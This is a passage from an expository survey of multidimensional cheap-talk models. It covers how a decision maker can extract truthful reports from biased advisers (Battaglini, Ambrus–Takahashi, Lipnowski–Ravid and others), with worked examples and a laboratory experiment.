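Unequal weights don't break the construction either, although they made a single adviser's exact reports unreliable. Suppose A minds squared errors on the first issue twice as much as on the second. His indifference curves are then ellipses, and the one through the decision maker's ideal action runs along (1, −4) at that point. If she uses this direction for A in place of (1, −2), his loss from a misreport of δ is

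2(δ − 2)² + (−4δ − 1)² = 9 + 18δ²,

so he tells the truth.

Battaglini extends this to other smooth, strictly concave payoffs. The decision maker's two directions are then the tangents to the advisers' indifference curves at her ideal action, as long as those tangents are not parallel.

### Why two advisers are enough for any number of issues

With more issues, each adviser can report on more directions. Suppose there are three. A wants one unit more on every issue, so his bias is (1, 1, 1). B would move one unit from the second issue to the first, so his bias is (1, −1, 0). If the state is (4, 2, 0), A reports that the first issue is 2 above the second and the second is 2 above the third, and B reports that the average is 2. The decision maker can work out the state from these two reports.

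A disagrees with the decision maker only about the total. His report of the differences can't change the total, so he has no reason to lie. B disagrees with her only about the difference between the first two issues. His report of the average moves her decisions on both by the same amount, so he has no reason to lie either. A could reveal the differences on his own, so B needs to supply only the average.

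Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2016) explain in *Robustness of Full Revelation in Multisender Cheap Talk* that, in the general case, the advisers' conflicts with the decision maker lie entirely within the plane containing the two bias vectors. With 100 issues, 98 independent directions are at right angles to both biases, and she can ask either adviser about those. She needs both advisers only for the remaining two directions.

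### Collusion

Two advisers who talk to each other beforehand might agree to lie. In state (3, 0), A and B would both prefer the action (4, 0), which would cut A's loss from 5 to 2 and B's from 2 to 1. To get it, A would have to report 1.33 instead of 1, and B 2.67 instead of 2.

Neither would keep to this plan. If A expects B to report 2.67, his best report is 1.13, which reduces his loss further, to 1.8. If B expects A to report 1.13, his best report is 2.07. Each time one of them adjusts to the other, their reports get closer to the truth.

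Battaglini proves that no such agreement can hold when losses are quadratic. If neither adviser has a reason to change his report, the action must lie on two lines through the true state, one in the direction of A's bias and the other in the direction of B's. These lines meet only at the true state. The proof covers agreements that each adviser is free to break. If A and B could sign a binding contract, they could still get (4, 0), and for some non-quadratic payoffs, even an informal agreement could hold.

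The rule of taking the lower report on a single issue is much easier to defeat. When A wants 0.1 more and B wants 0.2 more, both can report θ + 0.1. A then gets his ideal action. B would like a higher one but can't raise it alone, so he has no reason to change his report.

### When one adviser hears the other

The construction can fail if B hears A's report before making his own, because A can then lead B into a false report that benefits them both. Suppose the state is (3, 0) and A reports 1.33. B's best response is now 2.17 instead of 2, and the action is (3.5, −0.5). A's loss falls from 5 to 4.5 and B's from 2 to 0.5, while the decision maker's rises from 0 to 0.5.

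The 1999 draft shows that A can't gain in this way if the biases are at right angles, as with (2, 1) and (1, −2). B's response then moves the action only along his own bias, which doesn't benefit A.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, prove that two experts who give advice in sequence on a single issue never reveal everything. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and the decision maker may even learn everything if she lets the experts rebut each other. She therefore has a good reason to take the reports separately when there are several issues.

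### What each party must know

The decision maker must know the direction of each adviser's bias, because she uses it to choose what to ask. She doesn't need to know how large the biases are or how likely each state is. Battaglini points out that the decision maker would usually know her advisers better than they know each other, and that neither adviser needs to know the other's payoffs in full.

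According to the draft, both directions must nevertheless be common knowledge, since each adviser's coefficient depends on both. I think this requirement can be weaker. The decision maker can ask each adviser for the whole state, work out the coefficients herself, and use only one from each report. A's report then moves the action only along A's direction of agreement, whatever B's bias is. A must trust that she has chosen that direction correctly and that B is telling the truth, but he needn't know B's bias.

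The advisers must also expect her to use the reports in this way, because babbling remains an equilibrium.

### Committees and the Clean Air Act

In political science research on Congress, the "outlier principle" is the prediction that more extreme committees are less informative. Battaglini's result removes the theoretical basis for this prediction when a bill covers several issues and more than one group gives advice. Battaglini suggests that empirical work should examine whether advisers disagree with the legislature in different directions, rather than how far their ideal policies are from the legislature's.

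The result also makes it harder to tell who holds power. In the construction, the legislature chooses a line for each committee so that the committee's best recommendation along it is the one the legislature wants. Each committee then in effect chooses the policy along its line, and the legislature adopts every recommendation, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the committees control the legislature.

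The 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act fits the construction only partly. The carmakers addressed jobs and the environmentalists addressed health. But if the environmentalists were biased towards more protection of health, the construction would have the House rely on them about jobs and on the carmakers about health.

The debate would fit this account if the environmentalists agreed with the House about health but not about how much unemployment to accept, and the carmakers agreed with it about unemployment but not about health. The debate alone can't show whether they did.

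## When does full revelation by several advisers fail?

Battaglini's construction assumes that the decision maker can choose any action, that both advisers observe the state exactly, and that everyone expects to play this particular equilibrium. Real decisions often violate at least one of these assumptions.

### When choices are limited

In the earlier example of a budget for education, the military and healthcare, the policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending and the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending. Healthcare gets the rest, and each analyst would take money from healthcare to fund his favorite budget item.

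Ambrus and Takahashi point out that the two reports may add up to more than the whole budget. If education needs 0.5 and the military needs 0.4, but the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 0.7, the reports total 1.1. Whether the analyst gains by lying depends on the decision maker's response, which Bayes' rule does not determine, as with contradictory reports on one issue.

In this example, the policymaker can deter lying by cutting both lines until they fit the budget, say to 0.65 for education and 0.35 for the military. The right-wing analyst wanted more for the military, but his lie has reduced it. Neither analyst gains by lying as long as neither line gets more than the reported amount, because each analyst's favorite line is the one the other analyst reports on.

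Cutting both lines is also a reasonable response to a mistake. If one analyst occasionally observes a random state, reports that together exceed the budget mean that one of the figures is wrong. If the education figure is right, the military figure must be too high, and vice versa, so the decision maker's best estimate of each need is below the reported figure. By this calculation, the equilibrium passes Battaglini's test for random mistakes, however biased the analysts are.

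Suppose instead that the right-wing analyst would take the money for the military from education, and would like to move more than half the budget this way. When education needs the whole budget, he prefers every other allocation to the correct one. To keep him honest in that state, the policymaker must ignore him and give education everything whenever the left-wing analyst says it needs everything. But then the left-wing analyst will also say this when education needs only 99% of the budget. Full revelation is therefore impossible, even if the left-wing analyst's bias is small.

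### A test with two circles

Ambrus and Takahashi give a test for full revelation that applies to any set of possible states and any number of issues. It relies on the fact that any fully revealing equilibrium has an equivalent in which both advisers report the whole state.

With two issues, draw a circle around an adviser's ideal action that passes through the true state. He prefers every action inside the circle to the one that follows from the truth. Suppose adviser A reports θ and adviser B reports θ′. As with one issue, the decision maker's action must deter whichever of them lied, which gives two conditions:

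1. If B is honest, the state is θ′, and A must not gain from his lie. The action must therefore not lie inside A's circle for θ′.
2. If A is honest, the state is θ, and the action must not lie inside B's circle for θ.

Full revelation is possible exactly when at least one such action exists for every pair of reports. The action must also be an average of possible states, since otherwise no belief could justify it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the biases and the set of possible states, but not on how likely each state is.

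The mayor from the first section passes this test. Her advisers have biases of (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.3), so their circles have areas of 0.31 and 0.57. Her possible budgets form a square with an area of 1. Two circles with a total area of 0.88 can't cover it, so she always has an action that deters both advisers.

The test also implies that full revelation is always possible if the lengths of the two biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between two states. If full revelation is possible for some pair of biases, it remains possible when either bias shrinks.

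When the test fails, the decision maker cannot get arbitrarily close to full revelation either. Ambrus and Takahashi show that there are then two regions of states and a fixed margin of error such that, in every equilibrium, her action misses the state by more than that margin throughout at least one of the regions.

### Large biases in a bounded space

As an adviser's bias grows, his indifference circle approaches a straight line across the set of possible states, and he prefers every action on one side of it. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation remains possible at every size of bias only if a single state is the worst in both advisers' directions. The decision maker can use that state to punish contradictory reports.

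In the original budget example, this is the state where healthcare gets everything, because it gives nothing to either analyst's favorite line. If the possible states form a square, such a state exists whenever the advisers' biases do not point in opposite directions on any issue. For example, a budget of zero for roads and parks can deter two advisers who both want more of each.

If the possible states form a disc, no state is the worst in two different directions. On a disc of radius 1, full revelation is possible only if the biases point in exactly the same direction or neither is longer than 1.

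With one issue, two biases share a worst state when they point the same way but not when they are opposed. Therefore, whether there is one issue or many, similar biases of any size allow full revelation, but dissimilar biases allow it only if they are small enough. Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that the important difference between the older results and Battaglini's is boundedness, not the number of issues.

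Further rounds of talk can create new equilibria, because a lie may then lead to an uncertain outcome, which advisers with squared losses dislike. But when both biases are very large and one round can't produce full revelation, adding more rounds can't either.

### Near misses

In this equilibrium, the mayor must sometimes choose an action far from both reports, even when the reports nearly agree. Suppose roads and parks both need almost nothing. The head of public works reports (0, 0.01), and the second adviser reports (0, 0). The mayor can't choose (0, 0.01), because the head of public works would then gain from exaggerating when the truth was (0, 0). She can't choose (0, 0) either, because the second adviser would gain from understating parks when the truth was (0, 0.01). The nearest action that deters both lies is (0, 0.2), which gives parks twenty times the higher of the two reports.

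Ambrus and Takahashi study equilibria with a property they call diagonal continuity. As the two advisers' observations approach the same state, the decision maker's action must approach the action for that state. Small observation errors then cause only small mistakes, even if nobody expected errors.

Diagonal continuity rules out many equilibria. If the possible states form a two-dimensional region with a smooth boundary, no fully revealing equilibrium satisfies it unless the biases point in exactly the same direction, however small they are. On a square, none satisfies it if one adviser wants more on both issues and the other wants less on at least one, as in the mayor's case. The original budget example satisfies it because the policymaker makes only a small cut when the reports slightly exceed the budget.

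### What two very biased advisers can still reveal

When full revelation fails, the decision maker may still learn some of the information. The mayor's two advisers disagree about parks, but both want 0.3 more for roads. She can therefore ask each how much roads need, believe the lower answer, as in the example with one issue, and always give parks 0.5. If the two needs are independent and uniform, she learns exactly how much roads need and nothing about parks. Her expected loss falls from 0.167 to 0.083, and would still be 0.083 if both biases were a hundred times as large.

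If the needs were related, spillovers could give an adviser a reason to understate. Ambrus and Takahashi's general proof avoids this problem by dividing part of the state space into nested regions whose average states all lie on one line, along a direction that both advisers like. Each adviser names a region, and the decision maker believes whichever answer is worse for both advisers.

With at least two issues, there is an equilibrium with diagonal continuity that gives the decision maker a strictly higher expected payoff than babbling, provided that the biases are not exactly opposed and all states near the average state are possible. It remains an equilibrium however much the biases increase in size. Levy and Razin showed that a single adviser with a very large bias may be unable to convey anything. Ambrus and Takahashi don't know whether an equilibrium with the same properties generally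 exists when the biases are exactly opposed.

The rule of believing the lower report still fails Battaglini's test for random mistakes. Diagonal continuity protects the decision maker only against small errors, so she may still respond badly to large ones.

### Advisers who make mistakes

If advisers observe the state with error, the decision maker would like to combine their observations, but the advisers' biases make this difficult. Suppose A wants 1 more on the first issue, B wants 1 more on the second, and each observes both issues with independent errors of variance 0.01. The decision maker has almost no information of her own. In Battaglini's construction, she learns about the first issue from B and about the second from A, and her expected loss is 0.02. Averaging two honest reports on each issue would reduce the loss to 0.01. But A would then control half of her action on the first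 issue and would overstate that issue by 2 to raise the action by 1, so she has to give up half of the observations to keep the reports honest.

Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, describes a trade-off between how truthful each expert is and how many experts' signals the decision maker can combine. This trade-off makes full revelation impossible in his model with noise. However, the loss of information disappears in the limit as the experts' signals become more precise. It also disappears as the number of experts grows, even if each expert's signal is very noisy and all the experts have substantial, similar biases.

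Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, show how two advisers can come close to full revelation even on a single issue, if the range of possible states is large compared with the biases. They divide the range into short intervals and give each interval a two-part label. A reports the first part of the label and B reports the second. With three possible messages for each adviser, there are nine intervals:

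| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B's message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the state is in the fifth interval, A says 2 and B says 3. If A says 1 instead, the decision maker concludes that the state is in the seventh interval, and if he says 3, she concludes that it is in the third. If B lies instead, she concludes that it is in the second or the eighth. Neither adviser can change her action only slightly, so a slightly biased adviser tells the truth.

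If each adviser has ten messages, there are 100 intervals. If the state is uniform on [0, 1], every lie moves the action by at least 0.09. Both advisers are then honest if their biases are no larger than 0.04, and the decision maker learns the state to within 0.005. If both biases are 0.1, the construction fails however many intervals it uses. It therefore doesn't work for the mayor's roads budget, but it could work for advisers whose biases are small compared with the range of possible needs.

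Every pair of messages in this equilibrium corresponds to some interval, so the advisers can't contradict each other. If each adviser has a small enough chance of observing a random state, the decision maker's best responses barely change and both advisers remain honest. Ambrus and Lu extend the construction to several issues by dividing the space into small cubes. They note that the two parts of a label don't correspond to any natural dimensions of the problem, so they present the result mainly as a method for someone who can design how the advisers communicate.

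The recipe fails if both advisers' observations are always slightly wrong. Near a boundary between two intervals, A can't be sure which interval B observed, and mismatched reports would lead the decision maker to choose a distant action. A may therefore adjust his message so that a mismatch harms him less. B then responds, the boundary shifts, and the advisers may stop reporting honestly.

Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies. One is an impartial mediator who collects both reports and passes them to the decision maker if they are compatible. If they are not, he sends her a random pair that may lead her extremely far from the truth. This threat can deter every lie if the range of states is unlimited. The other remedy is a second round of talk. Adviser A begins by announcing how to divide the range so that everything adviser B could have observed falls inside one interval, and neither has to guess.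 In the version published in 2014, Ambrus and Lu claim nearly full revelation from slightly inaccurate observations only when the range is unlimited. In the 2013 version, they leave open how much the advisers can reveal in a single round without a mediator.

### The adviser she can ignore

A decision maker can always ignore one of her advisers, and an ignored adviser may as well babble. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, point out that any outcome possible with one cheap-talk adviser therefore remains possible with two. The best equilibrium can't get worse, but the decision maker isn't guaranteed to learn more.

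The mayor's game with two advisers has at least the following equilibria:

| What the mayor does | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores both advisers | 0.167 |
| Listens only to the head of public works, about each issue separately | 0.114 |
| Asks both about roads and believes the lower figure | 0.083 |
| Learns everything, with a suitable response to contradictions | 0 |

The theorems on full revelation prove that the equilibrium in the last row exists, but not that three people meeting for the first time would reach it.

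### When false reports are costly

Cheap talk assumes that lying carries no penalty, but a false claim can damage an adviser's reputation or expose him to a lawsuit. Kartik studies a single adviser who faces a penalty for misrepresenting what he knows. The adviser almost always claims a higher state than he would if the listener already knew the truth. However large the penalty, he still sends the same message in some of the highest states, so the listener cannot tell them apart.

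Sanesi and Vaccari ask what a second source adds when a source loses more by telling a larger lie. In their model, the state is a single number, and the decision maker chooses between yes and no, preferring yes when the state is above zero. One source leans more toward yes than she does, and the other leans more toward no.

Suppose first that only the source who favors yes speaks, and that the state is uniform between −1 and 1. A yes is worth θ + 0.5 to him, and a report of r costs him (r − θ)². The following outcomes are both equilibria:

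- The decision maker says yes to any report of at least 0.25. The source reports 0.25 whenever the state is between −0.25 and 0.25, and she wrongly says yes in an eighth of all states.
- She demands a report of at least 0.71. It would cost the source too much to claim this when the state is below zero, so she never makes a mistake.

In the second equilibrium, a skeptical decision maker learns everything she needs from one biased source. The source still exaggerates when the state is between 0 and 0.71, but this does no harm because yes is the right decision in that range.

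Sanesi and Vaccari study an equilibrium in which the opposed source also speaks. Both sources tell the truth in extreme states, but when the state is near zero, each randomizes between the truth and exaggeration. The second source makes it harder for the first to get a false yes, but his own lies can lead to a false no. The decision maker therefore does worse in this equilibrium than she would with one source and enough skepticism.

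To compare the two settings fairly, Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule to choose an equilibrium in both. Under this rule, roughly, a report should not become more persuasive just because the source uses it in many states. With one source, the rule selects the least informative equilibrium in the main family they study, the first of the two above. With two sources, it selects the equilibrium with randomization.

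Under this rule, the decision maker gains from the second source if the two are symmetric. She also gains if the second source's cost of lying is high enough. His mistakes then become rare, while he still limits what the first source can get away with. If reports are fully verifiable, two opposed sources lead to the right decision in every equilibrium. (Sanesi and Vaccari add that better decisions for her can still lower the total payoff of everyone involved.)

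A decision maker who can make lying more costly thus has more reason to seek a second opinion than one who relies on cheap talk. But this ranking depends on the selection rule. And because the model has only one issue and two actions, it doesn't show how lying costs would affect advisers who disagree with her in different directions.

### Two advisers in the laboratory

*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a small version of Battaglini's construction with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down, and its four combinations were equally likely. Two senders saw the state, and each privately recommended one of four actions to a receiver, who then chose. Each game had four sessions of 50 rounds. Players kept their roles, but the computer randomly regrouped them every round.

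The receiver earned 50 points if her action matched the state. Each sender preferred a different action, but he agreed with her about one part of the state if the other part was settled. For example, when the state was left and up, the first sender's favorite action was left and down, so he would tell the truth about left or right. The second sender would tell the truth about up or down. The receiver could learn the full state by believing each sender only about the part on which he agreed with her.

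The table shows how often the receiver chose the action that matched the state in the last 30 rounds. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time.

| Game | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| One sender | 39% |
| Two senders | 48% |
| One sender, closer interests | 45% |
| Two senders, closer interests | 73% |
| Two senders, each able to speak only about his own part | 84% |

In the games with "closer interests", each sender's favorite action always matched the receiver's on that sender's own part. In the basic game with two senders, the two differed on that part in one of the four states for each sender. Lai and colleagues treated each session as one observation and found that a second sender significantly increased the receivers' success in both comparisons.

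Both senders and receivers departed from the theory. When the first sender's favorite action agreed with the receiver's on left or right, he was usually honest. In the state left and up, for example, he said "left" 89% of the time in the basic game. But in the state left and down, his favorite action was right and up, and he recommended that action 47% of the time and the true state only 26% of the time.

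The second sender usually said "down", so a receiver who believed each sender only on his own part would have responded to this lie by choosing right and down, which paid the first sender nothing. But when the first sender recommended right and up and the second recommended left and down, receivers chose right and down only 52% of the time, and they gave the first sender his favorite action 33% of the time. The published frequencies imply that the lie earned him about 20 points on average, roughly the same as recommending the true state.

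When asked to predict the second sender's message in this state, first senders expected "down" 96% of the time, and he sent it 88% of the time. Misjudging each other therefore doesn't explain the senders' lies. They were more likely responding to receivers who didn't reliably separate the trustworthy part of a message from the rest. In the game with closer interests, receivers combined the two recommendations correctly at least 75% of the time, even when the messages completely contradicted each other.

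Restricting the messages helped most. When the first sender could say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down", receivers almost always followed both. Lai and colleagues also tried having the first sender report which diagonal of the two-by-two grid the state was on. This question was less natural but worked equally well, with 84% correct. These results suggest that a decision maker should ask each adviser only about the quantity on which she can trust him.

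Lai and colleagues tested Ambrus and Takahashi's objection directly in one treatment by removing the right-and-down state, which made "right" and "down" an impossible pair of messages. To keep both senders honest, the receiver would have to respond to this pair with left and up at least 80% of the time, even though left and up is the only remaining state that both messages contradict. Receivers did not do this, and the state, messages and action all agreed in only 50% of rounds, compared with 84% when all four states were possible.

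The receiver's task was easier in the experiment than in Battaglini's model because there were only four states and the payoff tables on the screen showed which part each sender agreed with her on. In the continuous model, she would have to work out the directions of agreement herself. Vespa and Wilson ran a related experiment with a richer state space, represented by circles. According to Lai and colleagues' account of a 2014 version, full revelation was possible there too, but partial revelation was the norm. Senders exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret their messages. Vespa and Wilson suggested that players might reason only a limited number of steps ahead about what the others would do.

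## What if both want the same outcome but weigh errors differently?

If an adviser and a decision maker want the same action but weigh errors differently, they conflict only when the decision maker can act on just part of what the adviser knows. Lipnowski and Ravid study this problem in the model that includes the school board and the union head.

Their main example is a firm whose owner must set development budgets for two products. The manager knows the right amounts, θ₁ and θ₂, measured as departures from the budgets that the owner would set without advice. The two amounts are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two budgets, the owner's loss is 98e₁² + 2e₂², perhaps because product 1 is her pet project. The manager's loss comes from the matrix S = [[3, 1], [1, 3]]:

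3e₁² + 3e₂² + 2e₁e₂ = 2(e₁ + e₂)² + (e₁ − e₂)².

The right-hand side shows that the manager puts a weight of 2 on getting the total budget right and 1 on getting the difference between the products right.

The owner has time to understand only one figure. Before she hears it, she decides how to interpret it by choosing two fixed numbers, d₁ and d₂. If the manager reports m, she sets the budgets at d₁m and d₂m. She would choose (1, 0) for a report about product 1 alone and (1/2, 1/2) for a report about the total. In the general model there are n issues and the adviser sends k numbers, with k below n. The decision maker's action is a = Dm, where D is a matrix with k linearly independent columns.

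### Why the manager can't report on product 1

The owner most wants to hear θ₁. Suppose she takes the report at face value, sets product 1's budget at m and leaves product 2's at zero. The manager then minimizes his loss by reporting m = θ₁ + θ₂/3. When product 2 needs more money, he inflates the request for product 1, because this brings the total closer to the right level.

If the owner expects this, she should treat the report as partly about product 2 and set the budgets at 0.9m and 0.3m. The manager then has a reason to put even more weight on product 2. The table, a new calculation from the same example, shows what happens if each keeps adjusting to the other. The owner's expected loss is 100 without advice, and her gain is the amount by which advice reduces it.

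| What the manager reports, up to scale | Owner's gain if she interprets it correctly |
|---|---|
| θ₁ | 98 |
| θ₁ + 0.33θ₂ | 88.4 |
| θ₁ + 0.60θ₂ | 72.6 |
| θ₁ + 0.78θ₂ | 61.8 |
| θ₁ + 0.88θ₂ | 56.0 |
| θ₁ + θ₂ (the limit) | 50 |

The process stops at the total. If the owner splits the reported total evenly between the products, the manager can change only the total, and he wants that to be right. A report of the difference is also credible if the owner uses it only to move money from one product to the other, because the manager then can't affect the total and has no reason to distort the difference. Either report is worth 50 to the owner, since it removes half the variance of each budget.

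The owner could do much better if she could commit in advance to how she would use the manager's report. Lipnowski and Ravid calculate that if she promised to set product 1's budget at m and never touch product 2's, the manager would report θ₁ + θ₂/3 and her gain would be 784/9, or about 87.1. But once she had his report, she would prefer to use it for both budgets, so he wouldn't believe a promise she was free to break. For almost all pairs of priorities, the decision maker gains from this kind of commitment. The adviser gains nothing from committing to a way of reporting, except that he can pick his favorite equilibrium.

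### Perspectives

Lipnowski and Ravid call a division of the decision into n issues a "perspective" if the right values of those issues are uncorrelated. They scale each issue to have a variance of 1. A perspective is the adviser's if his loss is also a weighted sum of squared errors on these issues, with no term that multiplies the errors on two different ones.

The total and the difference meet both conditions for the manager. Products 1 and 2 are the owner's perspective but not the manager's, because the term 2e₁e₂ links them in his loss even though they are uncorrelated.

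According to Proposition 1 in the paper, the adviser can truthfully report any k issues from his own perspective, and every equilibrium is equivalent to one in which he does so. The decision maker gets the reported issues exactly right and leaves the others at the levels she would have chosen without advice.

When the adviser reports one figure, this is the same eigenvector condition as for an adviser with a shifted ideal point, but without the extra requirement on his bias. In the manager's case, only the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) satisfy it.

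This condition doesn't depend on the decision maker's weights. The owner therefore can't make a report on product 1 credible by explaining how much she cares about that product. Her priorities determine how much each credible report is worth to her and might influence which one she and the adviser settle on, but they don't change which reports are credible.

That list is short only because the manager weights the total and the difference unequally. If he cared equally about errors on both products, with no term linking them, every direction would satisfy the condition, and he could report truthfully on product 1.

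### The school board

The school board cares mainly about the curriculum, and the union head cares mainly about staffing. If the two issues are uncorrelated, the union head can report on either one. Lipnowski and Ravid assume instead that the right decisions are normally distributed with variances of 1 and a positive correlation ρ. They work out the limit as the union head's weight on the curriculum goes to zero.

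The adviser can credibly report θ₂, the right staffing decision. The board follows the report on staffing and uses ρθ₂ as its estimate for the curriculum. He gets exactly the staffing he wants, so he has no reason to lie.

He can't credibly report θ₁, the right curriculum. If the board believed him, it would also set staffing at ρ times his report, so he would report θ₂/ρ to get the staffing right. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and θ₁ and θ₂ both equal 1. If he told the truth, the board would set staffing at 0.5, so he reports 2 instead. The board then gets staffing right but sets the curriculum at 2, twice what it should be.

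The union head's report on the curriculum is credible only if it reveals nothing about staffing. He can report θ₁ − ρθ₂, the part of the curriculum decision that staffing doesn't predict. The board then applies the report only to the curriculum, and he gains nothing by misreporting.

The board gains 2 + 98ρ² from the staffing report and 98(1 − ρ²) from the adjusted curriculum report. At a correlation of 0.5, these gains are 26.5 and 73.5. Above a correlation of about 0.70, the board gains more from the staffing report, even though it hardly cares about staffing, because that report is then more informative about the curriculum.

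### Is a like-minded adviser better?

Suppose the owner replaces her manager with one who has the same loss as she does, with a weight of 98 on product 1 and 2 on product 2. He can truthfully report the right budget for either product. She gains 98 if they discuss product 1 but only 2 if they discuss product 2. With the original manager, she gains 50 whichever issue they discuss.

A report's value to the decision maker depends on how much of the variance of each of her own issues it explains. The total explains half the variance of each product's budget, so reporting it is worth 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 2 = 50. The issues in any adviser's perspective together reveal the whole state, so in the owner's problem their values add up to 100. The middle row of the table adds a manager whose priorities lie between the other two.

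| Issues the manager can report | Owner's gain from the better one | Owner's gain from the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − θ₂ | 50 | 50 |
| 2θ₁ + θ₂ or θ₁ − 2θ₂ | 78.8 | 21.2 |
| θ₁ or θ₂ | 98 | 2 |

Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this trade-off. They fix the issues into which the decision maker divides the problem, but let her put any weights on them. Adviser A gives her at least as high a best-case payoff as adviser B for all weights if and only if the worst-case payoff A gives her is no higher than B's for all weights.

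When the weights are known, the trade-off is exact only if the owner can hear figures for half the issues. Suppose she and the original manager both put a weight of 1,000 on a third product, and she can still hear only one figure. The original manager's issues are worth 50, 50 and 1,000 to her, while the like-minded manager's are worth 98, 2 and 1,000. The best case is the same with either manager, but the worst case is better with the original one. She does well with an adviser who keeps her most important issue separate and mixes the others together.

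With a truly like-minded manager, though, the bad equilibrium in the two-product example hurts both of them, since the manager also gains 2 instead of 98. It persists only because neither can change the subject alone. If the owner applies every report to product 2, the manager can do no better than report on product 2. If they started from almost any other interpretation and adjusted to each other as in the first table, they would end up discussing product 1, which the manager weights most.

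A manager with weights of 2 and 98 is a more serious risk. He shares the owner's perspective, since he also treats the products as separate issues, but he would rather discuss product 2. An owner who wants a like-minded adviser should therefore check which issues the adviser ranks highest, as well as how he divides up the problem. She may not need to replace him, because she can change his priorities by changing his contract or the products he manages.

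Having to summarize creates a strategic problem even when both parties have identical payoffs. Bizzotto and Hancart (2025), in *Simple Communication*, study an expert who must condense several facts into one score for a decision maker with the same payoffs. They find that equilibrium payoffs can be lower than if the expert could commit to a score. When the facts are normally distributed, the linear scores that can occur in equilibrium are the best and the worst, judged before anyone knows the facts. The like-minded manager's reports, worth 98 and 2, show the same pattern. Lipnowski and Ravid extend the analysis to parties with different priorities and to more than one reported number.

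### How much attention to pay

The owner may be able to choose how many issues to hear about. Suppose she decides in advance, and each issue costs her 25 in time and effort. Her gains after this cost are as follows:

| Manager | One issue | Both issues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 50 |
| Like-minded, better issue first | 73 | 50 |
| Like-minded, worse issue first | −23 | 50 |

With the original manager, she listens to both issues. With a like-minded manager, she listens only to product 1 if she expects the good equilibrium. If she expects the bad equilibrium, she listens to both issues, because if she listened to only one, she would get only the report on product 2.

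The same logic holds with more issues. A decision maker who expects the best equilibrium hears the most valuable issues first, so each further issue is worth less, and she stops when the next one isn't worth the effort of hearing it. If she expects the worst equilibrium, each further issue is worth more than the last, so she listens to everything if the average issue is worth the effort and to nothing otherwise.

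The average value is the same whoever the adviser is, and in the example it is always 50. So when the decision maker can choose how much to hear, a like-minded adviser is no longer at a disadvantage. He is better than other advisers in the best case and no worse than them in the worst case.

Neither manager always gets more of the owner's attention. In the best case, she hears about both issues from the original manager if each costs less than 50, and otherwise hears nothing. She hears about both from the like-minded manager only if each costs less than 2, but she is willing to hear about product 1 at any cost up to 98.

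### How much depends on the restrictions

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the decision maker responds linearly. If the owner could decode any message, one number would be enough for both budgets. The manager could interleave their digits, sending 0.3572 for budgets of 0.37 and 0.52, and he would do so honestly because he wants both budgets to be right. The model therefore describes a limit on what the decision maker can think about, not on how much information a message can hold.

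If the decision maker can choose any action after hearing the message, the linear equilibria still exist when the state is normally distributed, but there may be others. Bizzotto and Hancart show that with squared losses and common interests, every equilibrium score is either linear or discrete.

The adviser also has no way to say that a different issue has become urgent. Suppose the manager and the owner always discuss the total, and the right budgets are 3 and −3. The manager truthfully reports a total of zero, and the owner leaves both budgets unchanged, although each is wrong by 3. Both would have preferred to discuss the difference between the budgets.

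Suppose the budgets are normally distributed and the manager can say "total" or "difference" before he gives the number. He names whichever issue leaves him with the smaller loss, which is the total in about 61% of states. The owner still does best to follow the number and leave the other issue at its default, because positive and negative values of that issue remain equally likely. By this new calculation, her gain rises from 50 to about 80. The basic model may therefore greatly understate how much people can communicate when they can easily choose which issue to talk about.

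Lipnowski and Ravid also require the decision maker to use her full capacity, which rules out babbling. If she could leave some of it unused, there would be equilibria in which the adviser reports fewer issues, or none. Both parties would be worse off in these equilibria, which disappear if there is some chance that she must use her full capacity and the adviser can't tell whether she must.

The assumption of a common ideal action matters more. If the manager's ideal action is also shifted, he can credibly report only the issues in his perspective on which he is unbiased. A manager who wants 0.1 more for each product can still report the difference between them. One who wants 0.1 more for product 1 alone is biased on both the total and the difference, so he can credibly report neither, however small the shift. This sudden failure probably comes from the linear response rule, since an adviser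 who is slightly biased on a single issue can still make fairly precise interval statements.

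## What if the decision maker does not know which way the adviser leans?

The decision maker must know the direction of the adviser's bias to find a direction of agreement, but she rarely knows it exactly. The mayor may know that her head of public works prefers roads to parks without knowing that his biases are in the ratio 3 to 1.

### What a wrong angle costs

Take the adviser with b = (2, 1) and two independent normal issues with variance 1. The decision maker asks him about a direction u, a vector of length 1 that she believes is at right angles to b. If he reports r, she chooses the action ru. If her direction is wrong by an angle φ, then b has a component along it of size |b| sin φ. When this component is positive, the adviser's loss is

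|ru − θ − b|² = (r − u·θ − |b| sin φ)² + terms that do not depend on r.

He therefore does best by reporting the truth plus |b| sin φ.

The adviser's bias b has a length of about 2.24, so if the decision maker is wrong about its direction by 10 degrees, he shifts his report by 0.39. If she believes him, this adds 0.15 to her expected loss. She still gains from listening, because his report removes a variance of 1. But if his bias is ten times as long, the same error leads him to shift his report by 3.9, which adds 15 to her loss. She would then do better to ignore him unless her angle was within 2.6 degrees of the right one.

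The size of the bias makes no difference if the decision maker has its direction exactly right, but if she is slightly wrong, the shift grows in proportion to the bias. The same formula applies to each adviser in Battaglini's construction, since each adviser's report moves the action along a single line.

### A lean that is zero on average

The decision maker may know that her direction is uncertain and have no reason to expect an error to one side more than the other. Let x = u·θ be the quantity she asks about, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let t be the adviser's lean, the component of his bias along u, so that he wants the action along u to be x + t. Only he knows t. She believes it is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and independent of the state.

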